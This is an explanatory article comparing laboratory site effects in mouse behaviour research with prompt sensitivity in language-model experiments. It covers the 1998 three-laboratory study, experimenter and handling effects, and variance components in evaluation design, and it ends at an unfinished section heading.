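# Apparatus differences between animal laboratories and prompt sensitivity in language-model experiments

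## Site effects, prompt variants and the terms used to measure them

An experimenter can run a test in only one way at a time. Mice are tested in one make of box, at one hour of the day, by one technician, and a language model is given one wording of the question. The experimenter then usually concludes that strain A is more active than strain B, or that model A reasons better than model B, without mentioning those details. An experiment run in a single way cannot show whether the conclusion also holds for other boxes or other wordings.

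Animal researchers call a difference in results between laboratories that set out to run the same test a site effect. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may similarly change their answers when researchers reword the prompt (the text a model receives), change its layout or reorder its parts. *The generalizability crisis*, by the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, describes the same problem in psychology. Psychologists routinely allow in their statistics for the chance that other people might have taken part, but few do the same for other stimuli, tasks or research sites, though they clearly mean their conclusions to cover those as well.

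A protocol is the full procedure of a test, including the equipment or prompt, the instructions, the order of the steps and the scoring. A facet is one way in which protocols can differ, such as wording, the order of the answer options or the time of testing. The term comes from generalisability theory, a statistical framework from the 1970s. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) explains that the theory starts by treating any single measurement as one draw from all the measurements that someone could have taken, and facets as the conditions that vary between them.

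### Several laboratories, one test

In a multi-laboratory animal study, several teams run what they intend to be the same test on the same kinds of animal, then compare results. Inbred mice suit these studies because animals of the same sex and strain are genetically identical, so a team in Oregon can test genetically the same subjects as a team in Alberta. Three North American laboratories did this in 1998 in the best-known study of this kind.

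*Systematic assessment of the replicability and generalizability of preclinical findings* (Arroyo-Araujo, Voelkl and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that illustrates most of the vocabulary. Seven laboratories measured how far mice travelled in fifteen minutes in an open field, a bare arena, after a dose of saline or of a drug that alters movement. Each laboratory first used its own protocol. Later all seven agreed on and followed a single protocol, which is called harmonisation. Standardisation, by contrast, means holding conditions constant within an experiment, so a laboratory can standardise strictly and still differ from the others in every condition it holds constant. For one group of mice, the laboratories also varied the time of testing and the light in the arena according to a plan. Such deliberate variation is called heterogenisation. A single laboratory can also heterogenise,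 for instance by having several experimenters share the testing. *Systematic heterogenisation to improve reproducibility in animal studies* (Suman and Lino de Oliveira, 2022) discusses designs for one site and for many.

Most laboratories standardise their conditions because animals tested under similar conditions respond similarly. A treatment's effect is then easier to detect and the experiment needs fewer animals, which is both an ethical gain and a saving. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* sets out this case before questioning it. Arroyo-Araujo and colleagues state the objection that mice tested under one narrow set of conditions represent only that set. The result may then fail to replicate in a laboratory whose conditions differ only slightly.

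Even a harmonised protocol leaves most of a mouse's life uncontrolled, so Wahlsten and colleagues (2003) distinguish the test situation from the laboratory environment. The test situation is the apparatus, stimuli and steps that act on the animal during the test. The laboratory environment is everything that acts on the animal before and outside the test. In *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior*, Wahlsten's colleague Crabbe (2004) lists local air and humidity, tap water, colony-room noise, lighting, cages, bedding and food as parts of the laboratory environment. Laboratories can buy the same bedding and food, but not the same air.

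Crabbe counts transport from the home cage, handling and the individual experimenter as part of testing, although transport and much of the handling happen before the test. The same technician may also clean the cages and run the maze. A strict division by time would therefore place transport in the laboratory environment and the technician in both categories. The choice of label matters little as long as the protocol records who did what, and when.

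### One model, many trials

A behavioural experiment on a language model treats the model as the subject and its answers as the behaviour. The researcher starts with a set of items, such as exam questions, moral dilemmas or pieces of code to repair. A prompt template contains the instruction, a slot for the item and a request for a particular answer format. Software puts each item into the slot, sends the text to the model and stores the reply.

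The harness is the software that gives the model its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), tools and context, and collects its answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes two kinds. An evaluation harness runs the tasks, records the steps and grades the results, while an agent harness lets the model call tools and work through many steps on its own. Anthropic adds that testing an agent means testing the agent harness and the model together. So "model A solved the task" often describes a result that also depended on an agent harness the sentence doesn't mention.

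A language model can give different replies to the same prompt. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Each run of an item is a trial, and researchers run several trials because one may succeed where the next fails. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. Messing (2026) explains in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, since the model may have been nearly undecided between two answers.

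Scoring is the last step of the protocol. If an item has a known answer, a short program can compare the reply with a key. Open-ended replies need a human grader or a second language model as a judge, which has its own prompt. Scoring therefore has facets that can vary, like the rest of the protocol.

A prompt variant is one of several versions of a prompt that the researcher intends to pose the same task. Whether they do needs checking, since rewording a prompt can easily change the task. Messing requires variants to keep the same task or scoring rubric, item content, answer format, level of reasoning and mode of scoring. A version that asks the model to reason step by step before it answers would not meet these requirements, and Messing would treat it as a separate factor in the design. Messing also counts each different harness as a different prompt variant, because the harness sets the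 system prompt, the tools and the agent's working loop. This simplifies the statistics, but an experimenter who changes the wording and the harness together will not know which one changed the score, so it is safer to record the harness as a separate facet.

### A change of level and a change of conclusion

Site effects take two forms, main effects and interactions. A main effect of site shifts all results by the same amount. Suppose laboratory 1 tests two strains of mice for activity, and strain A averages 20 and strain B averages 10. Laboratory 2 runs the same test and finds 30 and 20. Its mice are more active overall, perhaps because the room is darker, but strain A still leads by 10. An interaction is a change in the size or direction of the effect under study from one site or protocol to another. If laboratory 2 had instead found 20 for strain A and 25 for strain B, strain B would lead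 by 5, and the two laboratories would publish opposite conclusions about the same strains.

| Invented scores | Strain A (or model A) | Strain B (or model B) | Lead of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 (or prompt 1) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Laboratory 2 (or prompt 2), level moved | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Laboratory 2 (or prompt 2), conclusion reversed | 20 | 25 | −5 |

The same figures can describe two prompts and two models if we treat them as percentages of puzzles solved. Under prompt 1, model A solves 20 per cent and model B solves 10 per cent. Prompt 2 presents the same puzzles in a different layout. If A now solves 30 per cent and B solves 20 per cent, prompt 2 is easier for both models and A still does better. If A solves 20 per cent and B solves 25 per cent, which model looks better depends on the layout.

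A graph can show each laboratory as a line joining strain A's score to strain B's. A main effect of laboratory then appears as a gap between parallel lines, and an interaction between laboratory and strain appears as a difference in slope. *A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* presents its data this way and points out that consistent additive gaps between laboratories do not harm a comparison of genotypes within one laboratory.

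Main effects do distort comparisons across laboratories or prompts. In the milder case above, strain A in laboratory 1 and strain B in laboratory 2 both score 20. A reader who compared the two published numbers would conclude that the strains do not differ, although A scores 10 higher whenever both are tested in the same laboratory. A reader who compares two models' published scores runs the same risk if the developers used different prompts. A main effect also affects claims about an absolute level, such as a statement that a model solves a fifth of the puzzles.

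An interaction can change the size of a difference without reversing its direction. If laboratory 2 had found 30 and 28, strain A's lead would have shrunk from 10 to 2, and a small study could easily miss a lead that small. Some interactions also depend on the scale of measurement. If laboratory 2 had found 40 and 20, the lead in points would have doubled, but strain A would have scored twice as much as strain B in both laboratories. The interaction would therefore disappear on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances. No such change of scale would restore strain A's lead with scores of 20 and 25.

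In the reversed case, strain A averages 20 across the two laboratories and strain B averages 17.5, so A leads by 2.5, a difference that neither laboratory observed. This average difference may still be the right number for a claim about laboratories in general, but only if the researcher also reports how far each laboratory's difference is from it.

### More trials or more protocols

In real data, mice of one strain differ among themselves and a model's answers vary from trial to trial, so figures like the table's 20 and 25 might be due to chance. To judge that, an analyst divides the variation in the results among its sources. The part that comes from one source is called a variance component. In an experiment on language models, one component comes from the items, since some are harder than others. Another comes from the prompts, if one wording raises scores overall. A third comes from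 the interaction of prompt and model, and this is the component that can change how the models rank. Any variation between trials of the same item with the same prompt and model is noise from repeated sampling.

Separating these sources requires a crossed design, in which every model is tested on every item under every prompt, with more than one trial per combination. With a single trial, the analyst cannot separate the interaction among all the factors from noise and has to report the two as one number. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for example, reports a component for the joint effect of writer, task and rater that includes the leftover variance. Hung's experiment used a crossed design with repeated trials, putting 15 outcomes, including shutdown and loss of memory, to eight models in five question formats,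 five times each.

More trials and more protocols therefore reduce different errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model solves 60 per cent of a set of puzzles under one prompt, but would average 50 per cent over all the wordings that a sensible researcher might have chosen. Ten thousand trials under the one prompt will establish the 60 per cent figure very precisely, but will not bring the estimate closer to 50. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about language models that grade other models' work, where resampling at a fixed prompt measures the sampler's noise but not the effect of phrasing. Similarly, a laboratory that doubles its number of mice learns more about how the strains behave in its own rooms, but not about how they would behave in another laboratory.

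An error bar should be labelled with the variation it covers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, follows Biderman and colleagues in distinguishing variation due to the choice of items, repeated runs, and the prompt or scoring method. Its intervals cover only the choice of items, and the paper acknowledges that they exclude prompt variation. Stating this takes little effort and stops readers from assuming that a narrow interval means the result would hold under other prompts.

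The last term is the random effect, a factor whose tested levels the analyst treats as a sample from a larger set to which the result should apply. With a fixed effect, the analyst is interested in the tested levels themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a corresponding distinction for test questions in its February 2026 *New Report* on statistical models for AI evaluation. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is its performance across the wider set of similar questions. Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because the estimate depends on which questions were selected.

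The same factor can be random in one study and fixed in another. Messing treats items and prompt variants as random but models as fixed, because researchers usually choose a model deliberately and want to learn about that particular one. Hung treats the eight models as random. Both choices are valid because they support different claims. For laboratories, an analyst can include the interaction between treatment and laboratory as a random factor, which gives even a single-site study a margin of uncertainty that accounts for sites where it wasn't run. That margin depends on a reliable estimate of how much treatment effects vary between laboratories, and *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples* warns that most animal studies have no such estimate readily available.

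Treating a factor as random also assumes that its levels were sampled from a larger population. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three families of prompt as a sample from the broader universe of commonly used strategies, but researchers selected the three by hand, and the statistical model cannot be used to test whether they resemble that universe. The assumption does not help when a study has only one level of a facet. Hung's design allowed for variation in the deployment context and in how the prompt framed the model as an entity, but the experiment used only one level of each, so its data contain no information about the effect of changing either.

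## Three laboratories, identical equipment, different mouse behaviour

By the late 1990s geneticists could disable a single gene in mice and look for changes in behaviour that might reveal what the gene does. These knockout mice were often scarce, so usually only one laboratory tested a new line, with the boxes and procedures it already had. Laboratories that tested the same strains sometimes disagreed, and nobody could tell whether the cause was a difference in equipment or something less visible in the buildings, the staff or the care of the animals. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior*, tried to separate these possibilities. They used the same equipment and procedures in Portland, Oregon (Crabbe's laboratory), Edmonton, Alberta (Wahlsten's) and Albany, New York (Dudek's), and looked for remaining differences in behaviour.

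Each laboratory tested the same eight genetic groups. Six were inbred strains: A/J, BALB/cByJ, C57BL/6J, DBA/2J and two related strains, 129/Sv-ter and 129/SvEvTac. The seventh was a knockout lacking one type of serotonin receptor. Its breeders kept it on the 129/Sv-ter background, so ordinary 129/Sv-ter mice served as its comparison group, or wild type. The eighth, B6D2F2, was the second generation of a cross between C57BL/6J and DBA/2J.

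Half of the mice were male and half female. Half were born in the laboratory that tested them, and half came from outside as adults. Crabbe recalls that he and his colleagues had often heard that bought mice "behaved differently" because of the stress of shipping, but could find no data for or against the idea. Each laboratory had four mice for every combination of genetic group, sex and origin, which made 16 per group and 128 in all. Of the 384 mice across the three laboratories, Crabbe counts 379 as tested. The team calculated that these numbers gave it a 90 per cent chance of detecting a modest interaction between genetic group and laboratory.

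All three laboratories set up their mating pairs on 13 January 1998. The shipped mice, matched in age to the local ones, arrived in mid-March and had five weeks to settle in. Testing began at every site on 20 April, between 8.30 and 9.00 a.m. local time, when the mice were 77 days old.

### What the laboratories matched and what they could not

The three teams agreed on food, bedding, cage tops, the number of mice per cage, the light cycle and the days for changing cages and weighing mice. All three weaned pups at 21 days. Handlers wore gloves and never picked up a mouse with forceps. One laboratory normally tested mice during the dark phase and switched to the light phase for this study. In *Goals of the Study*, a University at Albany slide, the team described standardising "often to a level of minor nuance", which sometimes meant not using the best method for a task.

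Tap water, humidity, air handling and room layout still differed. Only Portland required filters over its cages. Each laboratory also had its own experimenters, who worked from cage numbers instead of strain names, but according to *Protocol Implementation*, another University at Albany slide, coat colour could reveal a mouse's strain. Each site ran the mice in its own randomised order.

Some tests were easier to match across sites than others. On the first day each mouse spent 15 minutes in an activity monitor, a box 40 centimetres square that automatically recorded how far the mouse moved. The manufacturer lent Edmonton monitors to match those in the other two laboratories. All three laboratories ran the monitors in darkness inside sound-deadened chambers. In the full analysis of the study, Wahlsten and colleagues (2003) say they chose darkness because they could match it across sites.

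The plus maze, used on the second day, isolated the mice less from the room. It is a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones, and researchers interpret more time spent on the open arms as a sign of less anxiety. Wahlsten built all the mazes and shipped them to the other sites, so the apparatus was the same. But a mouse on an open arm is exposed to the surrounding room, and the rooms were different.

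On the third day the mice had to stay on a turning rod, and on the fourth they had eight trials of swimming to a platform they could see. Wahlsten's laboratory supplied the water mazes too. On the fifth day each mouse went back into the activity monitor straight after an injection of cocaine, 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and its score was the change in distance travelled from the first day. The laboratories used the same dose, but Edmonton's cocaine came from a different source from the one used at the other sites.

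The last test took place in the home cage. After two days of rest, each mouse lived alone. It had only tap water for two days, then a choice for four days between tap water and tap water with 6 per cent alcohol. The test required little handling, but the water came from three different city supplies and the alcohol from different batches.

### The sandpaper on the rotarod

The turning rod, called a rotarod, speeds up until the mouse falls off, and researchers use the time to the fall to measure balance and coordination. Each mouse had ten trials, and in each trial the rod accelerated from rest to 100 revolutions per minute over 75 seconds. The team covered the plastic rod with sandpaper to give the mice a foothold.

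The rotarod protocol published by the University at Albany specifies the sandpaper's grit (320), the manufacturer's product code and the glue (rubber cement). Two machines had to stand on one table, 40 centimetres apart and 25 centimetres back from the front edge, so that mice at every site would be equally tempted to jump off. The experimenter sat four feet away.

Wahlsten and colleagues (2003) report that they even sent the same sandpaper for the rotating rod to every site by courier. But the glued seam where the ends of the sheet met differed between laboratories, and some mice gripped it and rode round with the rod. A mouse that does this stays on without balancing, so its time to fall measures how well it holds on. Where the seam offered a grip, a clinging mouse could outscore one that walked well but slipped.

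If some strains cling more readily than others, a seam that is easy to grip raises only their scores instead of shifting every strain's scores equally. The ranking of the strains would then change between sites even if every mouse had the same balance everywhere. An analyst with only the fall times would see an interaction between strain and laboratory and might look for its cause in how the animals were raised.

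The 1999 paper's table of effect sizes has no row for the rotarod. Its online supplement, the University at Albany's *Multi-Center Trial of a Standardized Battery of Tests of Mouse Behavior*, has a section on problems with the rotarod results. The protocol specified the grit, the glue and the distance to the chair, but a protocol covers only what its writers anticipate. In this case, someone had to watch the mice to learn that the test had changed.

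### Which results depended on the laboratory

For the other five tests, the team measured the size of each effect with partial omega squared, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the share of the variation that a factor would account for if it were the only factor in the design, so the values in a row need not add up to 1. A dash in the table below means that the effect was not statistically significant at the study's threshold, a p-value below 0.01.

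| Measure | Genetic group | Laboratory | Group-by-laboratory interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity: distance moved | 0.600 | 0.157 | 0.059 |
| Activity: vertical movements | 0.788 | 0.281 | – |
| Cocaine: change in distance | 0.338 | 0.053 | 0.086 |
| Plus maze: entries into any arm | 0.385 | 0.327 | 0.210 |
| Plus maze: time on open arms | 0.082 | 0.212 | 0.066 |
| Water escape: time to platform | 0.221 | – | – |
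| Alcohol consumed | 0.483 | – | – |
| Body weight | 0.408 | 0.204 | 0.071 |

Of the behaviours in the study, vertical movements came closest to showing a pure main effect of site. The laboratories differed considerably in how much their mice reared up, but the differences between strains did not change significantly from one laboratory to another. For entries into the arms of the plus maze, however, the strain-by-laboratory interaction alone reached 0.210, so the size of a strain difference depended heavily on the laboratory.

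In the activity monitor, Edmonton's mice moved more on average than those at the other two sites. A/J mice were fairly inactive everywhere and C57BL/6J mice very active everywhere, so any of the three laboratories would have told those two strains apart. But 129/SvEvTac mice were very inactive only in Albany. The effects of cocaine also differed by site. B6D2F2 mice responded strongly to it only in Portland, while the three groups of 129 stock, including the knockout, responded markedly only in Edmonton.

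The knockout mice differed from the wild type in different ways at each laboratory. In Portland the knockouts entered more arms of the plus maze than their wild-type relatives. In Albany they tended to enter fewer, and in Edmonton there was no difference. In the activity monitor the knockouts moved more than the wild type in Portland and Albany, but not in Edmonton. A team working carefully at a single site could have concluded that the missing receptor makes mice more active or that it has no effect on activity, depending on the site.

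Some of this disagreement must be chance, and the study offers a way to judge how much. Each laboratory ran its mice in two sets of 64, a week apart, so Crabbe and colleagues could correlate the strain averages from the two sets. For distance moved, the correlations at the three sites were 0.97, 0.74 and 0.87. For time on the open arms, they were only 0.32, 0.52 and 0.26. If a laboratory can't reproduce its own ranking of strains a week later, it is unlikely to match another laboratory's. So if two laboratories disagree on this measure about which strain is more anxious, that is only weak evidence that anything in their surroundings differed.

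The team's scoring of the plus maze may have added to the noise. Experimenters videotaped the mice on the maze. In *Highlights of Lessons from the Multi-Center Standardization Trial*, also from the University at Albany, the team called scoring from tape afterwards "a markedly inferior method" and recommended automated recording.

Running many tests also raises the chance of false positives. The full table in the 1999 paper covers eight measures and seven effects, or 56 significance tests. At a threshold of 0.01, these would produce about half a false positive on average if no effect were real, which is too few to account for the five significant interactions between genetic group and laboratory. *Controlling the false discovery rate in behavior genetics research* used the three-laboratory study as a worked example of a stricter approach, which limits the expected share of false findings among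 results declared significant. Wahlsten and colleagues (2003) found that their conclusions remained very similar under this approach.

Alcohol drinking did not depend on the laboratory. At all three sites, C57BL/6J mice strongly preferred the alcohol solution and DBA/2J mice avoided it, as they had in experiments since the 1950s. The authors noted that this test involved the least handling, which suggests that contact with people contributes to site effects. But the water escape test showed no significant effect of laboratory either, even though a person repeatedly had to put wet mice back in the water. The results of that test rest on only seven groups, because most A/J mice stayed near the wall and never reached the platform.

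Shipping had little effect on the behaviours measured in mice that had rested for five weeks, although some had come to Albany by truck from a nearby town and others had spent two days travelling to Edmonton in midwinter. Of the measures in the table, only the time to reach the platform differed significantly between shipped and local animals, with an effect size of 0.026. The study has no data on mice tested a few days after arrival.

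### No known cause

Crabbe states that the sources of the differences between the laboratories "could not be identified". The rotarod is an exception, because people could see that the apparatus was at fault. In the other tests the apparatus was the same and the mice used it as intended.

The study did rule out several explanations for the differences between sites, since age, time of day, cage size and the order of tests were the same everywhere. The paper also argues that the source of Edmonton's cocaine could not explain why only the 129-derived groups responded so strongly there. This is plausible but not conclusive, because strains can differ in the dose at which they begin to respond, and a slightly more potent batch might raise the scores of some strains far more than others.

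Body weight also varied between laboratories, and the interaction between laboratory and genetic group was as large for weight (0.071) as for distance moved. The mazes and activity boxes are unlikely to have made a strain heavier in one city than in another, so something else in the laboratory environment, perhaps the water or food bought from local vendors, probably affected the animals before testing. It is unknown whether the same thing also changed their behaviour.

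The experimenters may also have contributed to the differences, and later work on handling gives reason to suspect them. The person who ran the tests in Edmonton was highly allergic to mice and wore a respirator throughout. But the air, water and rooms also differed between sites, so a comparison of three sites cannot isolate the effect of the respirator. That would have required the same people to test mice in more than one laboratory, or several people to share the testing at each.

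### Large differences and moderate ones

The study attracted wide attention, and some journalists took it to mean that behavioural tests on mice are unreliable. Wahlsten and colleagues (2003) replied that their data contradict this. Most of the large differences between strains appeared in all three laboratories, though moderate ones often did not, especially when they involved the 129-derived groups.

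Whether laboratories agree on which of two mouse strains scores higher depends on the size of the interaction between strain and laboratory relative to the difference between the strains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the surroundings in one laboratory shift the gap between two strains by 5 points. If the strains differ by 30 points, every laboratory will still find the same one ahead, but if they differ by only 4, the order may reverse.

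This is a problem for research on single genes. The team had deliberately chosen strains known to behave very differently, so large genetic effects were expected, but disabling one gene usually has a much smaller effect. Crabbe and colleagues therefore advised researchers to repeat a small effect in their own laboratory before drawing conclusions. If possible, researchers should then test the animals in several laboratories and with several tests of the same trait, such as anxiety, before claiming that a gene influences it.

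The optimistic reading overstates the case in places. The 1999 paper puts the share of variability due to genetic group at 30 to 80 per cent for all the behaviours studied, but the effect sizes in its table are 0.221 for water escape and 0.082 for time on the open arms, where the laboratory mattered more than the strain. Stable activity scores therefore offer little reassurance to a researcher who uses the maze to study anxiety.

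A result can also replicate several times in one laboratory and later fail to appear there. Crabbe's group had earlier found that the serotonin knockouts drank much more alcohol than the wild type, and had replicated the result four times. In the three-laboratory study the difference appeared at no site, including Portland, where the group had first observed it. Crabbe and his colleagues suggested that the two lines might have drifted apart genetically in the colony that supplied them, or that something in Portland had since changed, such as the staff who cared for the animals, but they could not tell which.

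### Strain differences across fifty years

To see whether results from decades ago resemble recent ones, Wahlsten and Crabbe tested 21 inbred strains in Edmonton and Portland (Mouse Phenome Database, *Wahlsten1*, 2003), then looked for older studies that had used some of the same strains. Little resemblance would support the pessimists' fear that behaviour is unstable. Nobody had standardised anything across these experiments, and the apparatus often differed, so this was a much more demanding test than the 1998 comparison.

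Crabbe correlated each strain's average open-field activity in the new Edmonton results with the same strain's average in four other studies, the oldest from 1953. In each case the squared correlation was 0.90, so differences between strains in one study accounted for 90 per cent of the variation between strains in the other. Brain weight was no more consistent across studies than behaviour, though many researchers had expected it to be. Its correlations with the Edmonton results ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 for three studies and were much weaker for a fourth, from 1967, though that comparison included only four strains.

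Wahlsten, Bachmanov and colleagues (2006), in *Stability of inbred mouse strain differences in behavior and brain size*, extended the comparison to more laboratories and traits. Strain differences in activity and alcohol preference had remained stable for 40 to 50 years, with most correlations between 0.85 and 0.98. No strain was unusually stable or unstable in general. Recent studies agreed with one another no better than older ones did, so any improvements in laboratory practice since the 1950s had not made these results noticeably more consistent.

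These correlations ignore differences in level, so the correlation between two laboratories can be perfect even when every mouse in one is twice as active as its counterpart in the other. They are also insensitive to small reversals when the strains are far apart overall. Suppose five strains score 10, 12, 30, 48 and 50 in one laboratory and 12, 10, 30, 50 and 48 in another. The order of the bottom two strains is reversed, as is the order of the top two, yet the correlation is above 0.99. High correlations over half a century are therefore good evidence that large differences between strains last, but not that a difference of two points will.

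The plus maze results were again the least consistent. In the new survey, results from Edmonton and Portland matched fairly well, with a squared correlation of 0.78. Edmonton's results matched those of a 1993 study much less closely (0.37), because three of the seven shared strains behaved very differently in the two. The 2006 comparison found that strain averages on the maze often differed dramatically between laboratories and could also change when one laboratory moved to another site within the same university.

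## How handling, experimenters and test rooms change animal results

The three laboratories of 1998 differed in too many ways for anyone to learn why their results disagreed. Researchers have since looked for causes in two ways. Some search old test records for details that correlate with high or low scores, such as the season or the technician. Others change a single detail and compare the results. Searching records can cover many details with little effort, but a correlation doesn't show that a detail affects scores, so researchers have to change the detail to find out.

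### Who held the stopwatch

One laboratory that studied pain in mice used both methods. Its staff measured sensitivity to heat with the tail-withdrawal test. In this test, the experimenter lets a mouse walk into a pocket of cloth and cardboard, dips the end half of its tail into water at 49 °C, and times with a hand-held stopwatch how long it takes to pull the tail away. The score is the average of two timings, usually a few seconds.

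Between 1993 and 2001, eleven people in this laboratory tested 8,034 mice of 40 genotypes. Each of them learned the test from the principal investigator or a student he had trained, and their data counted only once their times were consistent and within the usual range. The staff also recorded the date, the hour, the number of mice in the cage and the order in which the mice were taken out. For her doctoral thesis, *Use of Inbred Strains for the Study of Individual Differences*, Chesler (2002) searched these records for the details that best predicted a mouse's score.

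She used a program that builds a decision tree. It tries every way of splitting the records in two by a single detail, such as one experimenter's mice against all the others, and keeps the split that leaves the times most alike within each part. It then splits each part again in the same way. The program scores each detail by how much of the variation its splits remove, and sets the top score at 100. The experimenter scored 100, followed by genotype at 78, season at 36, the number of mice per cage at 20, time of day at 17, sex at 15, humidity at 12 and order of testing at 9.

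So it was more useful to know who had tested a mouse than to know its strain. But two people had tested three quarters of the mice, six of the eleven experimenters had tested fewer than 200 each, and not every experimenter had tested every strain. If one person tends to record long times and tests most of the mice of one strain, that strain will look insensitive to heat.

Chesler therefore ran a balanced experiment with 192 new mice on a single day. The two people who had tested most of the mice in the archive, the principal investigator and a graduate student, tested 96 mice each. Each tested equal numbers of males and females from three inbred strains, in the morning and afternoon, at each of four positions in the testing order. All the mice were about six weeks old and lived four to a cage.

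Mice took 3.4 seconds on average to withdraw their tails when the principal investigator tested them and 2.1 seconds when the student did. This difference of 1.3 seconds was as large as the difference between the least sensitive strain, A/J, which averaged 3.2 seconds, and the most sensitive, C57BL/6J, which averaged 1.9. The experimenter accounted for 34 per cent of the variation in the times, strain for 27 per cent, and time of day and order of testing for about 3 per cent each.

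Most of the experimenter's influence was a main effect. The interaction between strain and experimenter was clearly significant but accounted for only 5 per cent of the variation. Having one person test all the mice therefore removes most of this influence from a comparison of strains.

The figure of 34 per cent is also specific to these two people. They were not a random pair, and their averages in the archive already differed by a full second. Two other members of the laboratory might have differed less, and three other strains might have differed more. The experiment confirms that experimenters can matter as much as genotype in this test, but it can't establish the usual ratio between the two effects.

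Chesler also added up the smaller terms and found that genotype accounted for 27 per cent of the variation, the environment for 45 and interactions between the two for 15, with 13 left unexplained. The journal article that followed, Chesler, Wilson and colleagues (2002), *Identification and ranking of genetic and laboratory environment factors*, gives 27, 42 and 18. The figures appear to differ because of how the effects of sex are classified. The thesis's table yields the published figures if those effects count as an interaction between genes and environment instead of as part of the environment.

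Nobody found out what the two experimenters did differently. Chesler, Wilson and Lariviere (2002), in *Influences of laboratory environment on behavior*, report that the experimenters' age, sex and experience did not correlate with the differences in the archive. They thought some people probably handled the mice in a more stressful way, but they had not measured stress. The thesis also lists smell, how easily a person gets a mouse out of its cage, and the experimenter's reaction time as possible causes. Slow reactions alone could hardly produce a gap of 1.3 seconds, but two people might disagree about which twitch counts as a vigorous withdrawal, so part of the gap might come from how they scored the mice.

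The number of mice per cage ranked fourth among the factors in the archive, but group size made no significant difference when Chesler housed 96 mice in groups of two or four for two weeks. That may have been too short, and the experiment left out extremes such as mice living alone. The number of mice per cage also fell from fourth place to seventh when she sorted the archive's cages into just two classes, crowded and uncrowded. A factor that looks important in the records may owe its rank to something else, such as the larger litters of some strains.

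Season and humidity may also have affected the results. The laboratory kept its temperature and lighting steady all year, but humidity drifted, and mice tended to withdraw their tails sooner when the air was damp. However, one person often did all the testing on a given day, so damp days coincided with particular experimenters in the records. Separating these effects would require controlling the humidity within a season.

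### Cage-mates, scent and the way to pick up a mouse

Order of testing ranked last in the archive, but it is the factor for which Chesler has the clearest evidence of a cause. The first mouse taken from a cage usually took longer to withdraw its tail than those that followed. She tested 32 mice from an outbred stock, returning some to their home cage, where other mice had yet to be tested, and moving the rest to a separate holding cage. The third and fourth mice differed significantly from the first when tested mice returned to the home cage, but there was no order effect when tested mice went to the holding cage. Something must therefore have passed from the tested mice to the untested ones. Chesler suggests a scent or calls too high for people to hear, but the experiment does not show which.

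The effect was larger in tests of painkillers. The first mouse taken from a cage needed 14.2 milligrams of morphine per kilogram of body weight to reach half of the maximum pain relief, and the fourth needed 22.0. If a technician always gave the drug to the first two mice and salt water to the last two, the drug would look more powerful than it is, and testing more mice would not correct this. Giving the drug and salt water in random order within each cage would remove the bias, and a holding cage should remove most of the effect itself.

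The experimenter's scent alone can affect results. *Behavior Testing in Rodents*, a survey of confounding factors, describes an experiment that appears to be the one Sorge and colleagues published in 2014. After an injection of an inflammatory agent, male and female mice showed less pain when a man was present than when a woman was. A woman wearing a T-shirt that a man had worn had the same effect as a man. The man and the woman in his shirt also raised the mice's blood levels of the stress hormone corticosterone, by about as much as 15 minutes of restraint did.

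The T-shirt is the most informative part of the design. Men and women may differ in height, voice and grip as well as smell, and simply comparing them could not show which difference the mice responded to. The shirt transferred only the smell, so smell is enough to produce the effect. The hormone measurements support the proposed mechanism, that the smell of a male causes stress and stress temporarily dulls pain, so a mouse that shows less pain in front of a man is not necessarily calmer.

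This result fits one feature of the tail-withdrawal experiment, in which a man recorded the longer times. It fits the archive less well, since the experimenter's sex did not correlate with the differences there. But eleven experimenters, several of whom tested very few mice, are a weak basis for ruling out an effect. The two sets of experiments also used different kinds of pain. *Bridging the Translational Divide in Pain Research* notes that other researchers have observed similar effects of the experimenter's gender in tests of pain in people.

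Stress is perhaps too easy an explanation for all of these findings, because it can change pain sensitivity in either direction, as Chesler acknowledges. The smell of a man makes mice less responsive to pain, while the company of cage-mates that have just been tested seems to make them more responsive. Stress could account for both results, so it explains little unless somebody measures it. Researchers measured stress in the observer experiments but not in the tail-withdrawal experiments.

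Many laboratories pick mice up by the tail. Others let the mouse walk into a tunnel and lift the tunnel, or scoop the mouse up in cupped hands. *Laboratory conditions matter* (Mallien, Munk and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the literature on housing, cites Hurst and West (2010) and Gouveia and Hurst for the finding that tunnels and cupped hands generally make mice calmer and their interactions with experimenters easier. A mouse that is still anxious from being lifted may explore less in a test, and a researcher could mistake this for an effect of its genes or of a drug.

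The benefit does not extend to every outcome. Mallien and colleagues found little direct evidence on how handling affects relations within a cage. In one study they cite, male C57BL/6 mice fought more when people moved them with forceps and less when people lifted them, whether by the tail or in a tube.

Whether the mice know the experimenter may also matter. *Experimenter familiarization is a crucial prerequisite for assessing behavioral outcomes* examined the effects of cage type, light cycle and familiarity with the experimenter on C57BL/6 mice, some with a nerve injury that causes lasting pain. The researchers measured traces of stress hormone in the droppings and concluded that mice accustomed to the experimenter were less stressed, with or without chronic pain. Familiarization is a practical remedy, because a laboratory can't always choose who runs a test but can usually give that person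 a few days with the animals first.

Published protocols seldom record who was in the room or whether tested mice were returned to their cage-mates, so few let a reader check for these effects. Mogil (2017), in *Laboratory environmental factors and pain behavior*, calls such factors "unknown unknowns". The order of testing was one of them until the holding-cage experiment.

### Four sites and one question about housing

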